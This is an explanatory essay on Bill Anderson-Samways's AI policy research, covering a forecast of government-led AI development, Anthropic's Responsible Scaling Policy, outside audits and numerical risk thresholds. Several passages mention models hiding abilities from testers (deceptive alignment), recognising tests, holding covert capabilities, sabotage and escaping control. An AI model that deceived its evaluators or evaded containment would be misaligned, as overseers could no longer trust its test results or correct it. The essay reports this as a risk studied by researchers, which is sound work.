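# Bill Anderson-Samways on frontier AI safety frameworks, security and regulation

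## His career and the safety policies he writes about

Bill Anderson-Samways is a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that publishes reports on AI policy and answers US government consultations. Most of his published work is about what rules should require of companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, and who should check that the companies comply. He and his co-authors have looked for answers in the policies AI companies write for themselves, in British government guidance, and in the record of American regulators of other hazards, such as laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

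Anderson-Samways has a Cambridge BA in politics and international relations and a Cambridge MPhil in Anthropocene studies, which concerns human impact on the planet. According to his Social Market Foundation profile, he worked on climate policy at the Westminster think tank before joining IAPS as a research analyst on its Policy and Standards team. He has since moved to the Frontier Security team. His subject, according to his IAPS profile, is partnerships between government and industry in the development, deployment and security of advanced AI.

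He spends most of his time outside IAPS, as a contract researcher on AI policy at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. He also works part-time, on secondment, at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. On 22 July 2026 the UK government announced in its *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet that the Institute would move from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Cabinet Office, and that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. His IAPS profile places the Institute in the Cabinet Office, so it describes his position after that change.

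IAPS lists five publications under his name. Four are signed reports, all co-written, and each rests on a different kind of evidence. *Catching Bugs* (December 2023) is a case study of how the United States regulates laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. *Responsible Scaling* (March 2024) compares the safety policy of the AI company Anthropic with a set of British guidelines. For *AI-Relevant Regulatory Precedents* (April 2024), he and his co-authors searched all US federal agencies for regulators whose work resembles the regulation of advanced AI. The fourth report, written with Oscar Delaney in 2025, forecasts whether the US government will itself build advanced AI.

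The fifth item, IAPS's *Response to the DOD RFI on Defense Industrial Base Adoption*, lists no authors. The think tank was answering a US Department of Defense request for comments on how the department's suppliers should adopt AI. Comments were due by 22 July 2024, according to *DOD Seeks Public Comment to Aid Its Adoption of AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley. IAPS recommended that three senior defense officials jointly chair a team to test general-purpose AI models bought through contractors, with common standards for robustness, security and transparency across the department. It also wanted the department to pay for testing tools that industry neglects and to draw on expertise from what was then the US AI Safety Institute.

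That response is the closest thing on the list to a publication about security, his stated field. The list includes no signed reports on China or on protecting model weights (the learned numbers a thief would have to copy to run a stolen model). Both subjects come up in the forecast he wrote with Delaney, but only as considerations within a different question.

### Whether a government or a company will build it

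Rules for AI companies matter most if companies go on building the leading systems, and in 2025 people disagreed about whether they would. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent writer on the future of AI, had predicted "some form of government AGI [artificial general intelligence] project" by 2027 or 2028. The forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney sought to estimate the probability of a government project by using a structured method to survey people who knew either forecasting or the US government.

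They first defined "advanced AI" as a system, which they called AIR-10, that makes leading research teams ten times faster at finding better algorithms and model designs. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, giving others one week with the new system, and asking judges to compare the results blind. A project counted as government-led only if the US government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. Under this demanding definition, a project would count as private even if the White House got daily reports on a company's training run and had the power to halt it, but never did, and the company then released the model as it liked. It would also count as private if the law obliged a company to hand over a copy of a model it had trained on its own initiative.

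The two authors invited 26 people from a longlist of 82, and 11 came to a three-hour online workshop. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were specialists in US AI policy, with experience in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies. The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), in which participants forecast alone, read one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them and forecast again. Unlike some older methods of this kind, it does not pressure participants to agree.

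Between the first forecasts and the discussion, participants also saw a dataset of 35 past American innovations, sorted into five groups. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects, 63% of the ambitious scientific and engineering ones, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, and 40% of the general-purpose technologies, but only 23% of the past AI developments. A simple statistical tool that weighted the five groups equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10.

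The participants ended well below that, giving an average probability of 34% that a government-led project builds and acquires AIR-10, assuming it first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy specialists 40%, but one group had six people and the other five, too few to conclude much from the difference. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%.

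They also split the 34% among five forms that such a project could take:

- a government-led consortium of two or more laboratories (14%)
- a contract with a single private company (9%)
- a government laboratory that does the work from start to finish (4%)
- nationalisation of a company partway through the project (4%)
- legal compulsion of a private company (3%)

Two participants pointed out that the consortium leads partly by definition, because any combination of two or more laboratories counts as one. Four participants gave a more substantive reason, that the government would not want to pick a winner among the leading companies and would prefer to draw on talent from several. Government laboratories did badly, with four participants considering them too far behind industry, in computing power and especially in staff, to reach AIR-10 first.

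Participants gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, if there were one. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 16% chance that the first AIR-10 belongs to the military or the intelligence agencies. In the historical data, the military or intelligence agencies controlled a much higher share of government-led projects, about 77% on a simple average, but the authors had not calculated this in time to show the workshop.

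Participants gave several reasons for discounting the historical record so heavily. Four expected the government to leave the lead to the private sector, out of market principles or for lack of expertise. Four said AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had started a project. Three thought the government more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it. On the other side, three participants cited national security, particularly a China that seemed close to matching or overtaking the United States, and five said that a military adversary with very advanced AI would make legal compulsion more likely. The forecast contains little else about China.

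The third objection changes how to read the headline number. A government that takes over a finished model is deeply involved in AI by any ordinary standard, but under the definition it falls in the other 66%. The forecast therefore implies that a company will probably decide when to train the first such system or what to do with it afterwards, not that there is a two-in-three chance the state stays out.

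The discussion did little to narrow the disagreement. Initial forecasts predicted final ones closely, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be perfect prediction). That alone is weak evidence that the forecasters kept their original views, because the R² would be just as high if everyone had raised their estimate by ten points. Eight of the eleven did raise their estimates after seeing the historical data, but the changes were small on average. The typical confidence interval was slightly wider at the end (50.1 percentage points) than at the start (48.9). *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* acknowledges that only two studies support the accuracy of this family of methods over such long periods, and that the true uncertainty could be wider than its intervals. Its advice is therefore modest. It recommends that policy researchers prepare for both a government-led and a private project,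 and gives work on the security of model weights as one example.

That conclusion seems proportionate to an exercise involving eleven people and three hours. Even so, the forecast gives a reason to care about the subject of his earlier reports. If companies will probably run the decisive training projects, much depends on the rules they follow, and in 2023 the companies had written most of those rules themselves.

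### Anthropic's 2023 policy

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which risks or capabilities in its models call for which safeguards. The developer's basic promise is that if a model proves capable of something dangerous, certain protections will be in place before the company goes further. This means the company doesn't commit to applying every precaution from the start. Anthropic published the first prominent example in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. "Scaling" is the industry's word for training ever larger models. Other companies followed with similar documents, which people sometimes also call RSPs.

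Anthropic modelled its policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use, under which more dangerous organisms require stricter handling. Its equivalent is the AI Safety Level, or ASL:

- **ASL-1** covers systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess.
- **ASL-2** covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Such a model might give some instructions for making a biological weapon, but too unreliably to be of use, or with nothing that a search engine would not turn up. Anthropic put its own models of the time here.
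- **ASL-3** covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that can to a limited degree act autonomously.
- **ASL-4** had no full definition in 2023. Anthropic offered some preliminary thoughts on it and undertook to work out the tests for it before training models at ASL-3.

The comparison with biosafety has an important limit. A laboratory generally knows which organism it is about to handle, but an AI developer does not know exactly what a new model will be able to do until it has at least partly trained it, so it has to determine the safety level as it goes. The policy therefore relied heavily on testing during training. Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. It also committed to testing every three months, because users and developers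 keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures deal with the risk of merely possessing a dangerous model, since someone might steal the weights or the model might escape control while the company was using it internally. At ASL-3 the aim was security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to succeed, and that even a state would find theft expensive. Deployment measures deal with the risk of letting people use the model. One ASL-3 requirement was that, before release, the model withstand testing by expert "red teams", people who deliberately try to get harmful help out of a model.

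Separating containment measures from deployment measures creates two stopping points. If tests partway through training show that a model has reached ASL-3 and the containment measures are not ready, Anthropic has to pause training, because an unreleased model is still worth stealing. If the containment measures are ready but the deployment measures are not, the company can keep and study the model but cannot release it. A policy that covered only release would miss the first case, which anyone worried about theft by foreign governments would probably consider more serious.

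Anthropic has revised the policy repeatedly since 2023, and later versions added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Anderson-Samways and Delaney note that their AIR-10 resembles that threshold but requires a tenfold acceleration, where Anthropic's test was a doubling in the rate of progress. In all the 2023 and 2024 versions, however, Anthropic wrote the rules and was chiefly responsible for judging its own compliance, so readers needed an outside standard to judge whether the rules were any good.

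### The British guidance

The UK government asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In late October, DSIT issued a companion document, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which set out practices that such policies might contain. No agreed standard existed at the time, and the document was meant to give governments, researchers and the companies a reference for assessing the policies.

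The guidance covers nine areas of practice. Several are specific technical or organisational tasks, such as testing models, protecting their weights, reporting vulnerabilities and labelling AI-generated material. The first area, which DSIT called "responsible capability scaling", is broader. It is in effect the government's description of what a safety framework should do, including how a company should assess risks, set the thresholds at which safeguards apply, and prepare in case it has to pause. Anderson-Samways and his co-authors later assessed Anthropic against this part of the guidance.

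DSIT did not make any of these practices compulsory. It offered them as options for a small number of frontier companies and said that the ideas were still developing. Anthropic's policy came out about a month before the guidance, so its drafters could not have worked from the final text, which limits how far one can fairly judge the policy against it.

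## Comparing Anthropic's policy with British guidance

In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues compared Anthropic's first policy with the UK guidance on responsible capability scaling, which contains 27 practices. To shorten the list, four IAPS researchers each picked the six they considered essential, meaning that without them any such policy would fail to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. After discussing their disagreements, they kept the eight practices that at least half of them thought essential. They combined two of these because both concern risk thresholds, which left seven. They then used their own judgement to describe how well Anthropic's policy followed each practice, without giving scores.

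An item needed votes from only two of the four people to make the list, which is a low bar. If four people each picked six items out of 27 at random, about six items would get two or more votes, so a list of eight is weak evidence of agreement. The authors' reasons for each choice support the list better, and most are hard to dispute. For example, thresholds have no effect unless a company attaches safeguards to them, and outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold if only the company checks.

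Securing model weights is not among the seven because the UK guidance treats it as a separate area of practice, outside the list of 27. The authors describe Anthropic's containment measures but do not assess whether they would prevent theft.

This method can find gaps in a written policy, but it can't show whether Anthropic follows the policy or whether following it makes a catastrophe less likely. An earlier, broader review had the same limits. In a rapid assessment published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in October 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had 15 researchers score six companies from zero to two on each of the 42 main practices in the UK guidance. Anthropic came first with 82%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75% each), OpenAI (74%), Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%). It did particularly well on responsible capability scaling, as the only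 one of the six that had published a policy on it. Having a published policy is a fair reason to rank Anthropic above its rivals, but it is little help in judging how good that policy was, which was the aim of the 2024 comparison.

### Testing and monitoring

The authors liked Anthropic's plan to assess risk by combining tests of what its models could already do with forecasts of what later models would do. A company needs forecasts to prepare in time, but AI capabilities are difficult to forecast. Tests are a stop-gap, because a model that already shows a dangerous ability needs safeguards immediately, regardless of the forecasts.

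Their main worry was that tests can understate a model's abilities, perhaps greatly. They cite experiments in which language models did better after researchers offered a $300,000 tip or prompted them to reason step by step. A company that has not tried such techniques may clear a model that a determined user could make dangerous. Future models might also have an incentive to hide abilities from their testers, a problem some researchers call deceptive alignment. In that case, Anthropic's promise to make an "affirmative case" for the safety of its ASL-4 models might be nearly impossible to keep with existing methods.

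The authors therefore wanted companies and governments to fund tests for deception and interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They also suggested combining the estimated chances that a model is deceiving its testers and that it has the ability being tested. This is difficult because a model that can fool its testers is also more likely to have other dangerous abilities.

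The first of these worries soon proved justified. According to its log of updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning. It thought the risk that it had badly underestimated a model was low. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work. The change may have been a sensible trade-off, but it loosened one of the commitments judged reasonably strong in the 2024 paper.

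Deception has since become a practical concern for the company. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes and recognise tests more often than it thinks. In February the company had already said that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

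The authors thought Anthropic's monitoring plans were better for the training period than for the period after release, when the policy seemed to rely on automated detection of harmful use. They considered this a strong measure but wanted human monitoring as well. They suggested that at higher safety levels Anthropic could copy the round-the-clock security operations centres that large companies use against hackers.

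The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later failure with a different cause, disclosed in the August 2026 risk report. Anthropic introduced automated filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on chats with its contractors until April 2026. Comparing the policy with the UK guidance could not have revealed this, because the safeguard was there on paper.

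### Safeguards and pauses

The authors called Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready a strength, and wanted other companies to copy it. They also liked that some requirements concerned results, so the company could not just run a test but had to keep reducing the risk until it fell below a set target. They complained that the thresholds were vague, especially for misuse, which made it impossible to tell whether the attached safeguards were adequate.

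They also approved of Anthropic's promise to plan ahead for a pause, because delay is expensive and an unprepared company will be reluctant to stop. They suggested that contracts with business customers allow for emergency pauses. They also saw a risk that customers would leave a company that had paused for a less responsible one that had not. To address this, they suggested that companies coordinate. A company that crossed an important threshold would tell the others, who might then have to pause and check their own models.

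Anthropic has since changed this part of its policy more than any other. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

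Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the paused developer will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

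The strength of this argument depends on the danger. If a rival sells an unguarded model that helps people make biological weapons, a pause at Anthropic will not stop people from getting that help. But a pause does prevent harm that only Anthropic's next model could cause, such as sabotage inside the company or misuse of the model's stolen weights. The argument also gives little weight to the chance that a pause by a leading company would persuade governments or competitors to act. The 2024 authors had noticed much the same problem and wanted more companies to make the promise, whereas Anthropic responded by weakening its own promise.

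The new policy keeps some conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will hold back a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will also delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these demanding conditions apply. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead largely because its rivals would impose the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

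The older promise was less firm than it looked. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capabilities without them. In a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, someone at Anthropic notes that the company could always revise the policy, although readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself. Still, the old policy required Anthropic to stop by default and made an exception for rivals' behaviour, whereas under the new policy a firm duty to stop depends on what rivals are doing.

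### Telling governments

The authors found almost nothing in the 2023 policy about informing governments. It mentioned only that Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions after consulting governments in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The authors wanted companies to share all their test results and risk assessments with the relevant agencies once a model passed a much lower threshold, perhaps ASL-3 or ASL-4. Anthropic was not unusual, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had found that none of the six companies did particularly well on sharing information with governments.

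For a time Anthropic came close to what the authors had asked for. In version 2.2 of its policy, the company promised to notify a relevant authority if a model needed protections stronger than ASL-2, according to Stelling and colleagues. Version 3.4 has no general promise of this kind. It commits the company to sharing with policymakers the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons, and leaves legal obligations that go beyond the policy to separate documents.

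Some of those obligations now come from state law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

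These laws meet only part of the recommendation. Companies file incident reports after something has gone wrong, but the authors wanted companies to alert the government when a model became dangerous, which could be months before anyone misused it. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A law like this makes companies' promises more credible but also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic has softened its own promises, but it gave a different reason for doing so.

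### Who checks the results

Anthropic's 2023 policy introduced outside audits only at ASL-4, when the authors thought the threat of a global catastrophe would already be extremely high. They wanted audits to begin at ASL-3, where Anthropic itself expected a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. The company planned to consult outside experts when designing its tests for biological and cyber risks, but the authors thought this insufficient because a company can run a well-designed test badly or read too much into a reassuring result. They wanted outsiders to verify the individual results as well as the methods.

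They drew a comparison with aviation, where manufacturers inspect their suppliers and the government is supposed to inspect the manufacturers. Their example was the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, after those checks had failed. The case shows why outside checks matter, but also that they can fail even when inspectors are in place.

Anthropic began using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and its policy still does not require outside review at that level. Version 3.4 requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. About once a year, a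 third party must check whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe. The audits that the authors wanted to bring forward to ASL-3 would have covered automated harm detection, so they might have revealed the eleven months of missing filters.

Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of several of its risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported that claim.

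The terms of these reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. On 15 October, five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and the company cannot veto their conclusions.

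METR assessed the August report's section on automated research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This supports the 2024 authors' case for checking results as well as methods, because two groups with access to much of the same evidence disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

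Outside readers can't settle that disagreement. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say where the redactions were and whether its conclusions depended on them, which is considerably better than disclosing nothing. But the public still has to trust METR on the most important evidence, much as it previously had to trust Anthropic.

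Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. It is therefore unclear when compulsory review begins, because the requirement applies to reports that cover a model over the threshold, and Anthropic reached its decision without naming one.

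Illinois will leave less to the company's discretion. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. That is almost four years after the authors asked companies to accept outside checks voluntarily, and more than two and a half years after Anthropic began using ASL-3 safeguards.

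### A comparison of twelve companies

The 2024 paper covered only Anthropic's policy because that policy was the original example and its concrete commitments held lessons for other companies. By 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues compared them all using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion and gave equal weight to four broad areas. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas, another did it for the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best existing text on every criterion.

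| Area | Anthropic | Median of twelve | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic came first again with 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's 2023 score of 82% measured agreement with a set of government suggestions for a new industry, across everything the company had published in response. The new score compares a single document with the standards of industries with decades of practice, a benchmark the assessors themselves call aspirational. The drop therefore does not mean that Anthropic's policy got worse. The assessors used version 2.2 of the policy, so the score does not reflect the 2026 rewrite.

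The detailed scores are more useful than the totals, and several relate to practices that the 2024 authors chose. Anthropic got full marks for specifying how often it would test its models, but 75% for external audit because its annual review covers only procedure. No company scored above 50% for a clear commitment to halt development if its safeguards proved insufficient. All twelve scored zero for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has since partly closed this gap by letting external reviewers publish anything except confidential information.

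This study has the same basic weakness as the two before it, because the researchers scored what companies had written down. A company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything, or for an auditor without the expertise to find problems. The researchers give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety documentation even though its framework promised to share test results. They also disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

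Even a company that copied the best of its peers would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, the lowest such score in any category. This is partly because no company had stated how likely a catastrophe of a given size would have to be to count as unacceptable.

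## Setting risk thresholds in numbers

Anderson-Samways and colleagues criticised Anthropic's thresholds as vague in the 2024 paper, and this criticism led to the paper's most distinctive proposal. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it caused a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse. The threshold for ASL-4 was tentatively defined as AI becoming "the primary source of risk" in a major area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought that experts could easily disagree about what either phrase meant, and that outsiders therefore could not verify a company's claim to be below the threshold. The UK guidance had recommended thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one.

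Their remedy was to copy industries that already set numerical limits on disaster risk. Regulators of hazardous sites often limit "societal risk", the risk of a single event that kills many people, expressed as the expected number of such events per year. They tend to be stricter about these events than about isolated deaths, partly because a disaster usually points to a serious safety failure. Anthropic's policy concerned catastrophes that kill thousands, so the authors looked up the limits for events with 1,000 or more deaths in a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues.

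The highest maximum in the survey was 1 in 10,000 per year, or about 1% per century. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set it in 1991 and later adopted a tenth of that figure, though the International Maritime Organization still uses the original for some purposes. The strictest was 1 in 10 billion per year, a Czech limit for hazardous facilities that may be unrealistic for many of them. Regulators often also set a "broadly acceptable" level, usually a hundredth of the maximum, at which operators need no further precautions. Between the two levels, operators must keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

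The authors "very tentatively" suggested that ASL-4 should start within the range of maximum tolerances, and ASL-3 at a level 100 times lower. A company that chose the most tolerant figure would class a model as ASL-4 if it created more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe per year, and as ASL-3 if the chance was above 1 in a million. At the strict end, the thresholds would be 1 in 10 billion for ASL-4 and 1 in a trillion for ASL-3. All these figures are for the risk before the company applies safeguards.

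For catastrophes larger than 1,000 deaths, the authors wanted proportionally lower tolerances. Regulators set such limits with F-N curves, which plot the frequency (F) of events that kill at least a given number of people (N). If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, 1 in 10,000 for a thousand deaths becomes 1 in 10 million for a million deaths. Dutch regulators have used a steeper curve, on which the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 10 billion. The choice of curve matters a lot for AI because the worst case could be far larger than an industrial accident.

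### Absolute and relative risk

Another problem with the "primary source" test was that it was relative. A relative threshold compares the risk from AI with the baseline, the risk that would exist without AI. An absolute threshold measures only how much risk AI adds. The authors wanted companies to use only absolute thresholds.

Suppose the baseline risk of a biological catastrophe is 1% a year, the estimate cited in the paper, and a new model adds 0.1 percentage points. That is ten times an absolute threshold of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), but only a tenth of the baseline, so AI is not the primary source of risk and the model stays below ASL-4. If advances in biotechnology then raised the baseline to 10%, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% to cross the relative threshold. If better defences instead cut the baseline to 0.05%, the same model would cross the relative threshold even though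 it was no more dangerous than before.

| Baseline risk per year | Added by the model | Absolute threshold of 0.01% | "Primary source" threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | Exceeded tenfold | Not reached (a tenth of baseline) |
| 10% | 0.1 points | Exceeded tenfold | Not reached (a hundredth of baseline) |
| 0.05% | 0.1 points | Exceeded tenfold | Crossed (twice the baseline) |

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, also favour absolute terms. They point out that the same percentage increase means far more deaths from heart attacks than from shark attacks.

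The example also shows why the authors thought Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold was too high. With a 1% baseline, AI would become the primary source of risk at about 1% a year, which is 100 times the most tolerant limit in the survey. This conclusion holds unless the baseline estimate is about 100 times too high. The estimate comes from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017). They counted 18 known or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, or about a 20% chance per year, and halved that because many of the cases occurred during rare wars between great powers. They then assumed a 1% chance for disasters that kill thousands or tens of thousands. They consider such figures useful only for comparing orders of magnitude, so the conclusion needs that 100-fold margin.

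The authors worried that under a relative threshold, companies would pick whichever baseline suited them. The 2017 paper shows how easy this would be. Its formula for terrorism with chemical or biological weapons implies a roughly 3% chance per year of an attack with over 1,000 casualties, three times the figure based on warfare.

An absolute threshold is the better measure of harm, but it still needs an agreed baseline. Many tests of dangerous abilities measure relative help, such as how much more often people succeed at a task with the model than with a search engine. If a company concludes that its model doubles the risk of an attack, the model adds one percentage point when the baseline is 1%, but only 0.01 points when the baseline is 0.01%. Under an absolute threshold, the company would therefore benefit from choosing a low baseline instead of a high one. Koessler and colleagues add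 that it is unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems, or those that competitors are expected to release. If it included competitors' future systems, each company might act recklessly because it expected the others to.

### Separate limits and a common standard

The authors also wanted separate thresholds for each type of risk, such as biological misuse and cyber misuse, because these call for different safeguards. Anthropic had promised to define the threats in each domain and was already testing for them separately, but its test results were hard to translate into a measure of public danger, such as an expected number of catastrophes per year. For example, a Claude 3 model would reach the ASL-3 boundary for autonomous replication if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, with one success in ten attempts counting as a pass.

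Companies that set separate thresholds for different risks also have to consider the combined risk. Koessler and colleagues cite American rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three later replaced them, leaving the total about the same. An AI company that accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of five types of misuse would be accepting about 1 in 2,000 overall.

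The authors proposed that DSIT, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, develop a standard so that companies would not settle these numbers alone. One reason was that a strict threshold at one company does little good if its rivals ignore it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. That seems right, because the people who would bear the risk are mostly outside the companies. For the same reason, the Forum seems the weakest of the three candidates.

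### Limits borrowed from industry

The origin of the British limit of 1 in 10,000 affects how well it transfers to AI. In October 2016, members of the survey team presented their results to a working group of the US pipeline regulator. According to their slides, *Paper Study on Risk Tolerance* (Rose, Flamberg and colleagues, 2016), the limit came from a study of Canvey Island, which had several hazardous chemical and petrochemical sites. After much public and government scrutiny, the risk there was considered "just tolerable" at one accident with 500 or more deaths every 5,000 years.

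That figure included the effect of existing safety measures, whereas the authors apply the limits to AI models before safeguards. A chemical plant with no safety equipment would presumably exceed the British limit by a wide margin, so the same number is much stricter for AI than for industry. The limits can still be used to decide when a model needs precautions, since a model above the maximum clearly needs special safeguards and one whose risk is broadly acceptable without any does not.

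The trigger does not specify how strong the safeguards must be. The example model, with a risk of 1 in 1,000, would need safeguards that cut its risk tenfold to reach 1 in 10,000, and a thousandfold to reach 1 in a million. The industrial limits would fit better as a target for the risk that remains after safeguards, because that is the risk they limit in industry.

A risk threshold also depends on how many sites or models it covers. The British figure that is ten times lower applies to a single site, while the 2008 limit for several sites together is in line with the old one. It is not obvious whether a limit for AI should apply to each model, as if it were a single site, or to a company's whole range of models. If 20 models each carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 1 in 500. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance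 Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) make the similar point that discussions tend to focus on individual companies, but society bears the risk from all of them together.

The limits also span a factor of a million. This makes no difference for the model in the example, which would be ASL-4 under any of them. But a model with a risk of 1 in 2 million would fall below ASL-3 under the most tolerant limit and exceed the ASL-4 threshold by a factor of 5,000 under the strictest. A second survey, cited by Koessler and colleagues, found similar disagreement. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, a British authority treats a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss authority sets the limit at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

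So the survey is good evidence that the "primary source" threshold was lax by industrial standards, but it can't show which number a company should choose. Agreement among regulators is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the countries surveyed had adapted British or Dutch criteria. The authors called their suggestions "very early recommendations".

### Estimating very small risks

A more serious difficulty is that it may be impossible to tell whether a model exceeds a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. Waiting for evidence would not help much, because even if the true risk were 1% a year, 100 times the threshold, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe in ten years.

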